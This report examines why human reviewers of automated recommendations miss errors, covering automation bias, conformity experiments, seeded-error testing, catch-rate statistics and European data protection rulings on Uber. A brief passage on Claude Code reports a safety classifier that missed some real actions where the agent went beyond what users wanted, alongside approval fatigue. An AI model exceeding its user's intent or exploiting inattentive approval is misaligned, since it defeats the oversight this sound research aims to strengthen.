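# Human review of automated recommendations under time pressure and group conformity

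## What reviewing an automated recommendation involves

Many organisations have a computer system propose a decision and a person check it before it takes effect. A pathologist checks a software estimate of how much of a tissue sample is tumour. A pilot considers a flight computer's advice, and an insurance clerk confirms or reverses a proposed refusal. In this report, the aid is the system that produces the recommendation, whether a simple monitor with fixed rules or a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. The reviewer is the person who can accept or overrule the recommendation.

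Human review only works if the reviewer notices when the automated recommendation is wrong and then acts on that judgment. Ordinary working conditions make both harder, because reviewers often have a few minutes per case and work among colleagues who may already have agreed with the recommendation. In the extreme case, review is nominal. It formally takes place but has almost no chance of changing a wrong outcome.

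### The task and its four outcomes

A full review has five steps:

1. Read the case: the claim form, the scan, the instrument readings, whatever evidence should settle the decision.
2. Read the recommendation, with any reasons or warnings attached to it.
3. Compare the two. Does the evidence support the recommendation, and does the file hold anything that the recommendation leaves out?
4. Accept or overrule.
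5. Record the decision, ideally with a reason.

Reviewers find errors by comparing the recommendation with their own judgment of the case, but this comparison leaves no record. A reviewer who skips it and clicks "accept" produces the same record as one who spent ten minutes on the file and agreed. Nothing forces reviewers to judge the case before they see the recommendation, either. If the screen opens on the recommendation, the reviewer reads the case already knowing the proposed answer.

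Each case ends in one of four ways:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrules |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid is right** | Correct decision | False override |
| **Aid is wrong** | Missed error | Caught error |

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations (the bottom row) that the reviewer overrules. Overruling a right recommendation (the top row) is a false override, which the catch rate does not count. A reviewer who overruled everything would therefore have a perfect catch rate but would be useless, because they would also reject every right recommendation.

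In a hypothetical insurance office, an automated aid recommends paying or refusing each of 600 claims a day, and 6% of those recommendations, or 36 a day, are wrong. Six reviewers have 360 minutes each per day, which gives 2,160 minutes in total, or 3.6 minutes a claim. Reviewers catch 30% of wrong recommendations at 3.6 minutes a claim, 50% at 6 minutes and 80% at 12. These catch rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

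At the assumed 30%, the office stops about 11 of the 36 wrong recommendations and lets about 25 through. Each reviewer sees 100 claims a day, of which six on average carry a wrong recommendation, and catches fewer than two of them. Meanwhile 564 recommendations are right. If the reviewers overrule just 11 of those, under 2%, they spoil as many decisions as they rescue. (Whether the damage is equal depends on what a wrongly refused claim costs compared with a wrongly paid one.)

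### Relying on the aid too much or too little

Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Neither term explains why the reviewer did so. A reviewer can read the whole file, think hard and still accept a wrong recommendation because the case was difficult. Another possible explanation is automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for evidence. The remedy depends on the cause. More training might help reviewers with difficult cases, but it does little when they don't open the file.

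Researchers distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by following a wrong output, for example by refusing a claim because the automated aid says the policy had lapsed, although the file contains the renewal. In an error of omission, the aid fails to flag a problem, such as a duplicate invoice, and the reviewer misses it too. Where every case arrives with a recommendation, both errors can count as accepting a wrong recommendation. Checking the aid's stated reason would expose the lapsed-policy error, but the reviewer would find the duplicate invoice only by examining the file independently.

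Research on automation bias began in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very but not perfectly reliable, and the people who worked without it did better. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Students using a basic simulator and a 1990s system monitor differ from professionals using current software, so the study shows that an imperfect aid can make people perform worse but is weak evidence of how often this happens.

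*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from a newer experiment with professionals. In it, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with predictions from an AI model. The predictions improved performance overall, but experts whose own estimates had been right sometimes gave wrong ones after faulty advice. The researchers counted these cases as automation bias, which occurred at a rate of about 7%. Some of that 7% may be ordinary variation, since an expert who reads the same image twice will not always give the same figure. Still, the rate falls within the 6% to 11% that the paper quotes from earlier studies in other medical fields.

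Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. An anchored reviewer examines the evidence, but starts from the aid's answer and does not move far enough away from it. For example, an expert who would have estimated a tumour share of 40% unaided might settle on 52% after seeing the aid's estimate of 60%. In the pathology experiment, experts gave the aid's prediction nearly as much weight in their final estimates as their own earlier judgements.

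Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally a rational way to use it. This becomes harmful when reviewers move as readily towards a wrong figure as towards a right one.

### Why accepting is the cheapest "good enough" answer

Reviewers don't have to be lazy for any of this to happen. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed that people sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examine options one after another and take the first satisfactory one. Someone selling a house sets an acceptable price and takes an offer that meets it, without knowing what the next buyer would have paid. A chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without looking for another. Simon offered this as a simpler alternative to traditional economic theory, which described a rational person as someone who knows the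 options, can put a value on every possible outcome and picks the option that promises most. He objected that there was no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity.

The following year Simon used the verb "satisfice" for this kind of choice, in contrast to "optimize". Satisficing means stopping at the first option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best. Simon tried the approach on two middle-game chess positions, where a sequence of sixteen moves allows roughly $10^{24}$ legal variations, and found that examining fewer than 100 was enough.

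Simon was writing about choice in general, so applying his model to review extends it slightly. The recommendation is often the first option the reviewer sees, and it is already complete. In the claims office, 94 of every 100 recommendations are right, so a reviewer who accepted them all unread would be right just as often. Overruling takes more work, because the reviewer has to find the flaw, settle on a different answer and perhaps defend it to someone. If "good enough" means a plausible answer that will not cause trouble today, a reviewer who follows Simon's model will almost always accept the recommendation.

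A reviewer's standard for an adequate check can also change. Simon suggested, as what he called a vague principle, that a person's aspiration level (the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory) rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A reviewer with a growing queue cannot check every file thoroughly, so if the principle holds, less thorough checks will gradually come to feel adequate.

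But satisficing, as Simon defined it, does not license skipping the comparison. Write $S'$ for a set of satisfactory outcomes and $S_a$ for the set of outcomes that might follow from option $a$. The person choosing looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory:

$$S_a \subseteq S'$$

Before the reviewer opens the file, "accept" might lead to a correct settlement or a wrong one. The wrong settlement lies outside $S'$, so the option does not yet qualify. The reviewer has to gather information until they can rule out the wrong settlement or, since certainty is rare in real claims, judge it unlikely enough to ignore. Simon's chess player likewise works through the opponent's possible replies before committing to a promising move.

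Reviewers who satisfice skip the search for alternatives, while those showing automation bias skip checking the recommendation they already have. A review doesn't require a search for the best possible answer, but it does require that check.

### Going along with other people

Colleagues also supply answers that the reviewer has not worked out, and people go along with colleagues for more than one reason. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, published in 1955 by the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard, distinguishes two kinds of influence. Under informational influence, people accept what others say as evidence about reality, because the others are probably right. Under normative influence, people conform to others' expectations because doing so brings solidarity, while disagreeing is uncomfortable or has bad consequences, such as alienation.

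Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes a well-known experiment in which groups of seven to nine male students said aloud, in turn, which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one student in each group were working for the experimenter, and they unanimously gave a wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People who match such lines alone err less than 1% of the time. The 123 students whom Asch placed in the minority accepted the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of the judgements, though about a quarter of them never did.

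Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities added little. With one truthful partner, they made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. In later interviews, some of those who had yielded said they had quickly decided the others must be right, which is informational conformity. Some said they had not wanted to spoil the results, and others said they had taken their disagreement as a sign of a defect they had to hide. The subjects were American students in the 1950s. Macmillan's *Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions* sums up later repeats of the experiment, which found some decline in conformity in North America since then and some variation between cultures, but considerable conformity wherever researchers ran it.

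Deutsch and Gerard tried to remove the normative part of conformity. They tested 101 students, some face to face with three accomplices and others behind partitions. Students behind partitions answered by pressing a button and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' answers. The others' answers were wrong on 24 judgements. Students who sat face to face made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction, and students behind partitions made 5.92. Most of the effect therefore remained behind partitions, and Deutsch and Gerard interpreted what remained as largely informational. The experiment did not fully separate the two influences, because some students had not understood that the others could not identify their answers.

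The experimenters then told students behind partitions that they belonged to a group, and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. This shared incentive for accuracy roughly doubled the average number of errors, to 12.47. Seven of the 15 students in that condition mentioned, without prompting, a sense of obligation to the others.

Students made fewer errors when they wrote their answers down before seeing anyone else's. Students behind partitions made 1.38 errors if they first wrote their judgements on a sheet that they signed and later handed in, against 5.92 if they wrote nothing. Those who wrote on a pad and wiped it clean after each round, so that nobody else would know their answers, made 3.90. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that writing on the pad kept students from misremembering what they had thought before the others answered. Having to stand by the answer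 in public seems to account for much of the remaining reduction in errors. Each condition had only 11 to 15 students, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap between 1.38 and 5.92 is large.

These students were judging lines that they could see or had seen seconds before. A claims reviewer three minutes into a long file has much less evidence to rely on, and Deutsch and Gerard found slightly more yielding when students judged from memory (2.60 errors per series, against 2.20 with the lines in view). Informational conformity is often sensible in such a position. If two careful colleagues have approved a refusal, that is evidence that the refusal is right, unless both simply followed the aid, in which case the reviewer is counting one judgement as three.

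Deutsch and Gerard considered a person who judges which of two lines is longer and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument disagrees. The person might well be swayed, but hardly by a wish to meet the instrument's expectations. On this view, an aid exerts only informational influence, while colleagues exert both informational and normative influence. A recent experiment fits this view reasonably well. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 online participants advice from one or several AI models on tasks such as predicting a stranger's income. Strong agreement among the models fostered over-reliance, and a single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform. Presenting the models in a more human-like way did not increase that pressure on average. The distinction is less clear in workplaces, though, because a reviewer may suspect that the manager who bought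 the aid expects people to agree with it.

When reviewers decide in a meeting, these pressures can lead to premature convergence, in which the group settles on an answer before its members have shared and weighed what they know. A confident first speaker and a time limit may be enough to cause this. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis proposed a more specific hypothesis, based on historical cases such as the American decision to back the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that the wish for unanimity in a cohesive group can become strong enough to suppress critical judgement, especially under the stress of a crisis. He thought members hold back their doubts because they have internalised the group's norms, rather than because they fear punishment.

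## Testing whether review is real or a formality

Time pressure and the wish to agree can weaken a review without leaving any trace in the paperwork, so an organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers catch errors has to measure it. It can't infer this from the share of recommendations that reviewers accept, which is the figure it usually has.

### Why a high agreement rate proves little

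Suppose the reviewers in the claims office accept 96% of the aid's 600 recommendations a day and overrule the other 24. If all 24 recommendations were wrong, the reviewers catch 24 of the day's 36 errors, or 67%. If all 24 were right, they catch no errors and spoil 24 good decisions. A 96% acceptance rate is therefore consistent with any catch rate from 0% to 67%. At the assumed catch rate of 30%, about 11 of the overrides are caught errors and the other 13 are false overrides.

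Let $w$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $C$ the catch rate and $F$ the share of right recommendations that reviewers overrule. The overall override rate is then

$$O = wC + (1 - w)F$$

The office can read $O$ from its records, but it doesn't know $C$ or $F$ and can't solve for both with one equation. It also doesn't know $w$ unless someone has checked the aid against settled cases.

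High agreement can still show that a review is failing. Because $F$ can't be negative, the catch rate can't exceed $O/w$. If the reviewers accepted 99% of recommendations, they would overrule six claims a day and could catch at most six of the 36 errors, or 17%. But this inference depends on a separate estimate of how often the aid is wrong. With a better aid that made only three errors a day, the same six overrides could include all three. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn against confusing these two situations, since people may approve most outputs unchanged either because the model is strong or because the review is only a formality.

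An approval rate from software development has this ambiguity. Claude Code is an AI system that writes and runs code, and by default it needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts. The company also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

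Users approve 93% of prompts, which is consistent with fatigue but also with attentive users and an aid that mostly proposes sensible commands. If 1% of the proposed commands would do damage, the 7% that users refuse could include all of the damaging ones or none. Some refusals may have nothing to do with danger, since users can change their minds about what they want. Anthropic doesn't report a catch rate, the share of harmful actions that users stop.

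Review time is a somewhat better clue, but mainly when it is very short. If the office's logs show that a reviewer had a 20-page file open for ten seconds, the reviewer didn't read it. Ten minutes is much weaker evidence of a real review, because the file may sit open while the reviewer answers email, or the reviewer may read every page looking for reasons to agree.

### Measures of reliance

Written as formulas, the catch rate and the false override rate are:

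$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{\text{wrong recommendations overruled}}{\text{all wrong recommendations}}$$

$$\text{false override rate} = \frac{\text{right recommendations overruled}}{\text{all right recommendations}}$$

The catch rate and the false override rate are only informative together. A reviewer who overruled 4% of claims at random would have a rate of 4% on both, and would match the office's 96% agreement without reading anything. A reviewer who can tell good recommendations from bad ones has a catch rate well above the false override rate. In the example, the office's reviewers have a catch rate of 30% and a false override rate of about 2.3% (13 of 564), so they do better than chance, although more than half of their overrides are mistakes.

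Neither measure reveals whether the aid changed the reviewer's mind. A reviewer who accepts a wrong refusal may have been about to refuse the claim anyway. To separate influence from ordinary error, the reviewer has to record an answer before seeing the recommendation and another one afterwards. The cases of interest are those in which the first answer differs from the aid's:

$$\text{switch share} = \frac{\text{cases in which the reviewer moves to the aid's answer}}{\text{cases in which the first answer differed from the aid's}}$$

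$$\text{correct answers kept} = \frac{\text{correct first answers kept against a wrong aid}}{\text{all correct first answers that met a wrong aid}}$$

Suppose the office's reviewers initially disagree with the aid on 50 test claims. The aid is right on 30 of them and the reviewers on 20. The reviewers then switch to the aid's answer on 24 of the 30 and on 12 of the 20. Their overall switch share of 72% (36 of 50) doesn't by itself show excessive deference, because 24 of those switches corrected a mistake and 12 introduced one. More worrying, the reviewers kept only eight of their 20 correct answers, or 40%. The pathology experiment measured automation bias by the same kind of comparison.

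Where the answer is a number, such as the size of a payout, researchers can measure how far the reviewer moves. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

A reviewer who first values a claim at £2,000, sees a recommendation of £3,000 and settles on £2,500 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. A negative weight means they moved away from it, and a weight above 1 means they went past it. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. If the recommendation had been £2,010 and the reviewer had settled on £2,030 after rereading an invoice, the weight would be 3, although the recommendation probably had little to do with the change.

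A weight of advice alone doesn't show whether the reviewer was wise to change their estimate, so it helps to calculate it separately for good and bad advice. Reviewers who average 0.5 for both are not telling the two apart.

Another drawback of all the measures that need a first answer is that asking for one changes the review. Deutsch and Gerard's students yielded less to the group once they had written an answer down. An office that collects first answers for a month therefore learns how its reviewers behave when they have to commit to an answer, and they may behave worse once it stops collecting them.

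### Running a seeded-error test

Measuring the catch rate requires recommendations that the office knows to be wrong. A seeded-error test places them in the ordinary queue. Kasneci and Kasneci list the detection rate for seeded errors among the indicators of real oversight, but their paper is a perspective piece with no data on how such tests turn out. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, includes a similar idea in its audit toolkit. Its *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information among the options that organisations might consider to ensure that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

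In the claims office, a test could run as follows:

1. Collect closed claims whose right outcome is no longer in doubt. Two experienced assessors judge each one separately, without a time limit, and the office discards any claim on which they differ.
2. Attach a wrong recommendation to 100 of these claims, in the aid's usual format and with its usual level of confidence. Copy errors that the aid has really made, including wrong payments, wrong refusals, false reasons and missing warnings.
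3. Attach right recommendations to another 100. Otherwise reviewers may learn that a file which looks slightly old always contains an error.
4. Write down the pass mark, and what will happen if the reviewers miss it, before the test begins.
5. Mix the claims into the normal queue over 20 working days, five wrong and five right each day, spread across all six reviewers. Keep the usual time limit.
6. Stop every test claim before it can have any effect.
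7. Count the errors caught, then look at the misses. Did the reviewer open the file? Did they reach the page that contradicted the recommendation?

At this pace the test adds ten claims to the daily 600 and takes about 36 minutes of the office's 2,160. It raises the share of wrong recommendations in the queue from 6% to 6.7%. The increase needs to be small because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a test that added many would overstate how well the reviewers normally catch them.

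Anthropic's testing of an automated classifier illustrates why seeded errors should resemble real ones. The classifier was built to replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts and block dangerous actions. It missed 17% of 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The comparison is loose because the two sets contain different kinds of action, but the synthetic result alone would have made the classifier look much safer.

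A test built from real errors can include only those that somebody noticed. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, and the claims office could likewise copy only the past errors that somebody found. If unnoticed errors are harder to spot, the test will overestimate the catch rate.

### How precise the result is

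Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 100 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 30%, but another 100 seeds would probably give a somewhat different number. For $n$ seeds and an observed catch rate $\hat p$, a standard formula for the 95% range is the Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

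If reviewers catch 30 of 100 seeds, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 22% to 40%. If they catch six of 20, which is also 30%, it runs from about 15% to 52%. With the smaller test, the office couldn't distinguish its present catch rate from the 50% that the example assumes for reviewers with six minutes a claim. The formula assumes that each seed is an independent draw. If 60 of the 100 seeds contained the same trick, or one reviewer handled most of them, the uncertainty would be greater than the interval shows.

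Small tests are better for detecting a very poor review than for measuring how well a decent one works. If reviewers caught none of 20 seeded errors, the confidence interval for their catch rate would run from 0% to about 16%, which is enough to conclude that the review needs attention.

A test of 100 seeds can't rank individual reviewers, because each of the six would see about 17. Someone who caught three and someone who caught seven might be equally good.

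The office can measure the false override rate without seeding errors. It overrules only 24 claims a day, so an experienced assessor can re-examine all of them in under five hours, at 12 minutes each. The audit would also help estimate the missing $w$. If it finds that 11 overrides a day corrected a real error, and the seeded test puts the catch rate at 30%, the aid makes about $11 / 0.30 \approx 37$ errors a day. The interval for the catch rate gives a range of about 28 to 50. This estimate works only if reviewers find the seeded errors about as hard to catch as the real ones.

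Instead of seeding, the office could re-examine a random sample of accepted claims. This would reveal the errors that reviewers actually miss, not imitations of them, but it takes many hours. In the example, 25 of the 576 claims that reviewers accept each day are wrong, or about one in 23. Even an auditor who made no mistakes would have to read about 2,300 accepted claims to find 100 missed errors, which would take roughly 460 hours at 12 minutes per claim. A small audit is still useful for checking whether the seeds resemble the aid's actual mistakes.

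### Keeping the test safe and fair

A seeded error that goes out as a real decision could leave someone without money they need. The test should therefore use closed claims and never alter the recommendation on a live one. The software should block payments and letters for every test claim number. Someone outside the review team should hold the list of seeded errors and check it against each day's outgoing decisions. If any seeded error gets through, the office should stop the test until it has found out why. Closed files also contain real people's details, so the office should remove whatever the reviewer doesn't need to judge the claim.

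Test decisions also need to stay out of the aid's training data. Some organisations use reviewers' corrections to improve the aid, and training it on deliberately wrong recommendations, many of them marked "accepted", would reinforce those errors. The ICO treats this as a general risk of human review and expects documented controls to prevent reviewers' mistakes from introducing errors into the system's later decisions.

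Reviewers should know in advance that tests take place, but not when or on which claims. Secret tests can make reviewers suspect that management is collecting evidence against them, which would make them less frank in their reviews. Announcing the tests may make reviewers more alert for a while, which helps if the tests continue, but a single announced test probably overstates how well the office does in an ordinary month. The office shouldn't discipline anyone over the results, because 17 seeded errors are too few to judge an individual. It can show each reviewer the errors they missed, soon enough for them to remember the case.

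Claimants also wait slightly longer while reviewers work on claims that don't exist. At ten claims in 610 the delay is small, and it seems worth accepting to find out whether the other 600 get a proper check.

### Where reviewers stop looking

Studies of real workplaces seldom measure what share of errors reviewers catch, but they can show which parts of a case reviewers skip. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about overseeing agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks on their own. Nearly all used agents several times a week. The developers rarely watched an agent work and mostly reviewed the result.

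The researchers found four shortcuts in these reviews. Developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries and output for signs of trouble. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A log of that review would show that the developer had read all the evidence, even though they admitted that they could not judge the language.

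Another participant, however, read and approved every line of code in serious projects, because colleagues would rely on that person to know how it worked. Several developers were far more relaxed about prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts developers took as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, and use Simon's term "satisficing" to describe them.

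The interviews don't show how many mistakes got through, because the developers were describing their own habits and could hardly count errors they had failed to notice. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The agents they used in mid-2025 were also weaker than today's. If newer agents make fewer mistakes, the same shortcuts will let fewer through, but each one may be harder to notice.

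The study does offer a guide to writing seeds, because each shortcut suggests an error that a reviewer taking it would miss. The claims office could seed a recommendation whose summary sounds sensible but contradicts the file, or a claim that passes every automatic check but is invalid. It could put the decisive fact deep in an attachment, or use a type of policy that the reviewer rarely handles.

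Reviewers can also examine one kind of recommendation carefully and accept another without checking it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers that use automated scores to sort job applicants. The employers argued that people made the decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or responses of low-scoring applicants. For those applicants, the managers were "rubber-stamping" the score or not intervening at all.

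An average catch rate would hide a failure to catch one kind of error. Suppose the claims office's 36 daily errors are split evenly between wrong payments and wrong refusals. If reviewers catch 60% of the wrong payments and none of the wrong refusals, the overall rate is 30%, but the review protects no one whose claim was wrongly refused. A seeded test should include enough errors of each kind to measure both catch rates, and report them separately.

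### What the law requires

In European data protection law, the quality of a human review can decide whether an automated decision is lawful. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) lists contract, legal obligation and consent as the three exceptions. An organisation outside those exceptions therefore needs a human to take part in the decision, and someone who merely approves every recommendation may not count.

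Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* summarises official guidance that reviewers must actively check, weigh up and interpret the recommendation, and consider all the available input data. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that they should not "routinely" apply the recommendation to an individual. A reviewer of an excellent aid will agree with it almost every time, so "routinely" should be taken to mean without assessing the case, rather than often.

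The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered such a review in April 2023, in a case that drivers had brought against Uber. Uber argued that its risk team in Kraków investigated by hand whenever its software signalled possible fraud. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court rejected this defence and found that the reviews were only symbolic. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes the lack of examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently.

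The ruling makes it risky to rely on merely having a review team. Uber lost because it couldn't show that its reviews were more than a gesture. The court didn't need to establish how many honest drivers the team wrongly left blocked, and it didn't do so. The claims office could easily provide examples if asked, since it overrules the recommendation on 24 claims a day, even if all 24 were false overrides.

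A much larger case is still in progress. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. According to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, the authority concluded that between 2018 and 2022 the company had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without meaningful human involvement. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. The Dutch authority's standard is that human intervention must be effective and able to change the outcome, according to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*.

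Uber has appealed. According to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, the company maintains that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The two sides therefore disagree about the law and about whether any human took part in some of these decisions.

Under Article 22A, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added to the UK's version of the GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, dates the change to 5 February 2026 and describes it as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Organisations still need to know which of their decisions count as automated, because those safeguards depend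 on it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), therefore treats human review both as something that helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and as a compliance task in itself.

ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is the regulator's draft guidance on the new rules for automated decision-making (ADM). It lists five criteria for meaningful involvement. The right-hand column below suggests evidence the claims office could collect for each.

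| What the reviewer should do or have | Possible evidence in the claims office |
|---|---|
| Assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Timestamps that place the review before any payment or refusal |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Overrides that changed what the claimant received |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Written authority to overrule, and no penalty for using it |
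| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Seeded-error results for each type of error |
| Take into account the data and factors behind the decision | Screen logs, and recorded reasons that refer to the file |

The draft requires reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. It rejects ad hoc spot checks because they would leave some decisions with no human involvement. A seeded test is compatible with this requirement if it measures the reviewers and they still check every claim. But the draft sets no minimum catch rate, so an office could meet most of the criteria on paper and still miss 70% of its errors.

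The regulator published the draft on 31 March 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May, that final guidance was due in the summer, and that a statutory code was unlikely to take effect before 2027. In November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still referred to the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the older version remains available until the final text appears.

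The EU's AI Act adds a separate duty for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues, Article 14 requires people to keep meaningful control over these systems, which includes being able to understand their limitations and detect anomalies. This duty doesn't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new start dates for the high-risk rules.

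### Whether a requirement for review can do harm

All these rules assume that adding a person makes an automated decision safer. Requiring human review could have the opposite effect if it makes a flawed aid acceptable. Suppose the claims office's managers would never let software that makes 36 errors a day decide claims by itself, but they adopt it because a person signs off on each decision. The sign-off also reassures regulators and claimants. If the reviewers catch 30% of the errors, about 25 wrong decisions still go out each day, and the reviewer who signed off can be blamed when a claimant complains.

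Kasneci and Kasneci call this kind of nominal review "fictional human oversight" and attribute it to reviewers' lack of time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. They argue that in these conditions a recorded review is poor evidence that the organisation could detect or stop anything.

If that is the usual result, it might be sensible to stop treating review as a safeguard. An organisation could then use an aid only if it was good enough to run unsupervised. This argument is strong wherever nobody measures the review, because managers' confidence then depends on an assumption about people that the research described earlier does little to support.

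The best reply is that organisations can test the assumption. Kasneci and Kasneci themselves want organisations to test reviewing power explicitly instead of just claiming that humans are involved, and to set failure thresholds at which they withdraw the system. Managers in the claims office might decide that the aid is justified only if no more than ten wrong decisions a day get past review. Reviewers would then have to catch at least 26 of the 36 errors, or 72%. If they caught only 22% to 40% in a seeded test, the managers would have to improve the review or switch off the aid.

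This reply works only if somebody acts on a bad result, and an organisation that has already paid for the aid has reasons to choose easy seeds or a low pass mark. An outside auditor could choose both instead. Some decisions also have no settled right answer to score reviewers against. For example, nobody can establish whether a rejected job applicant would have done well.

A seeded test also measures reviewers against the organisation's standards, without checking whether those standards are fair. If an office has an unfair rule of refusing every claim that arrives a day late, even if the claimant was in hospital, a reviewer who applies the rule will score full marks. Reviewers with authority over single cases can't fix a rule like that, and a high catch rate doesn't justify keeping it.

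## What a deadline does to a single reviewer

A seeded-error test may show that an office's reviewers miss most wrong recommendations, but it won't show why. Lack of time is an obvious possible cause. The claims office allows 3.6 minutes a claim, and the worked example assumes that reviewers would catch more errors if they had longer. Experiments mostly support that assumption, but they give weaker support to the popular explanation that hurried people always rely more on the aid.

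The evidence is also thin. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) note in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that research on AI assistance has mostly studied people without deadlines. Most experiments that do impose a deadline use tasks that last seconds, so their results apply only roughly to reviewing a 20-page claim file.

### Working faster, reading less, changing method

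A reviewer with less time per claim can at first do the same work faster. Reading speed soon reaches a limit, and the reviewer has to skip something, perhaps the attachments. With even less time, the reviewer may switch to another method, such as accepting every recommendation that carries no warning. The reviewer then no longer compares those recommendations with the evidence, as someone reading faster still would, and the aid's warnings determine which claims are properly checked.

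A luggage-screening experiment directly measured how much information people leave out under time pressure. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and then had to uncover it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag they inspected. Participants who had 5 seconds per bag detected threats less well than those who had 10, and they inspected less of the bags that contained no threat.

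A security screener who finds a knife can stop looking, but can safely answer "no threat" only after a full search. Similarly, to confirm that a recommendation is right, a reviewer has to go through the file and find nothing wrong. A deadline cuts that search short. Since most recommendations are right, the reviewer rarely learns what a shorter search can miss.

The bag searches also show that a sensible shortcut can make people worse at finding unusual cases. When a bag held a threat, it lay in the same quarter of the image 70% of the time, and participants were faster and more accurate when it was there than when it was elsewhere. A claims reviewer who always checks the policy dates first will likewise catch the usual errors quickly but be worse at catching unusual ones.

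An automated aid can further reduce how much a reviewer searches. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey asked participants to find target letters in a simulated medical image. Participants searched less when time was short, and also when a highly reliable aid advised them. The researchers concluded that participants were following the aid without checking it thoroughly. The deadline made participants worse at the task when they worked alone but not when they had the aid. Even so, participants with the aid always did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

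### The recommendation as a head start

Psychologists often model a quick choice between two answers as a running tally of evidence. Each thing the reviewer notices counts towards accepting or overruling the recommendation, and the reviewer decides when the tally is high enough or time runs out. In the simplest version, a recommendation gives "accept" a head start because the reviewer knows that the system is usually right.

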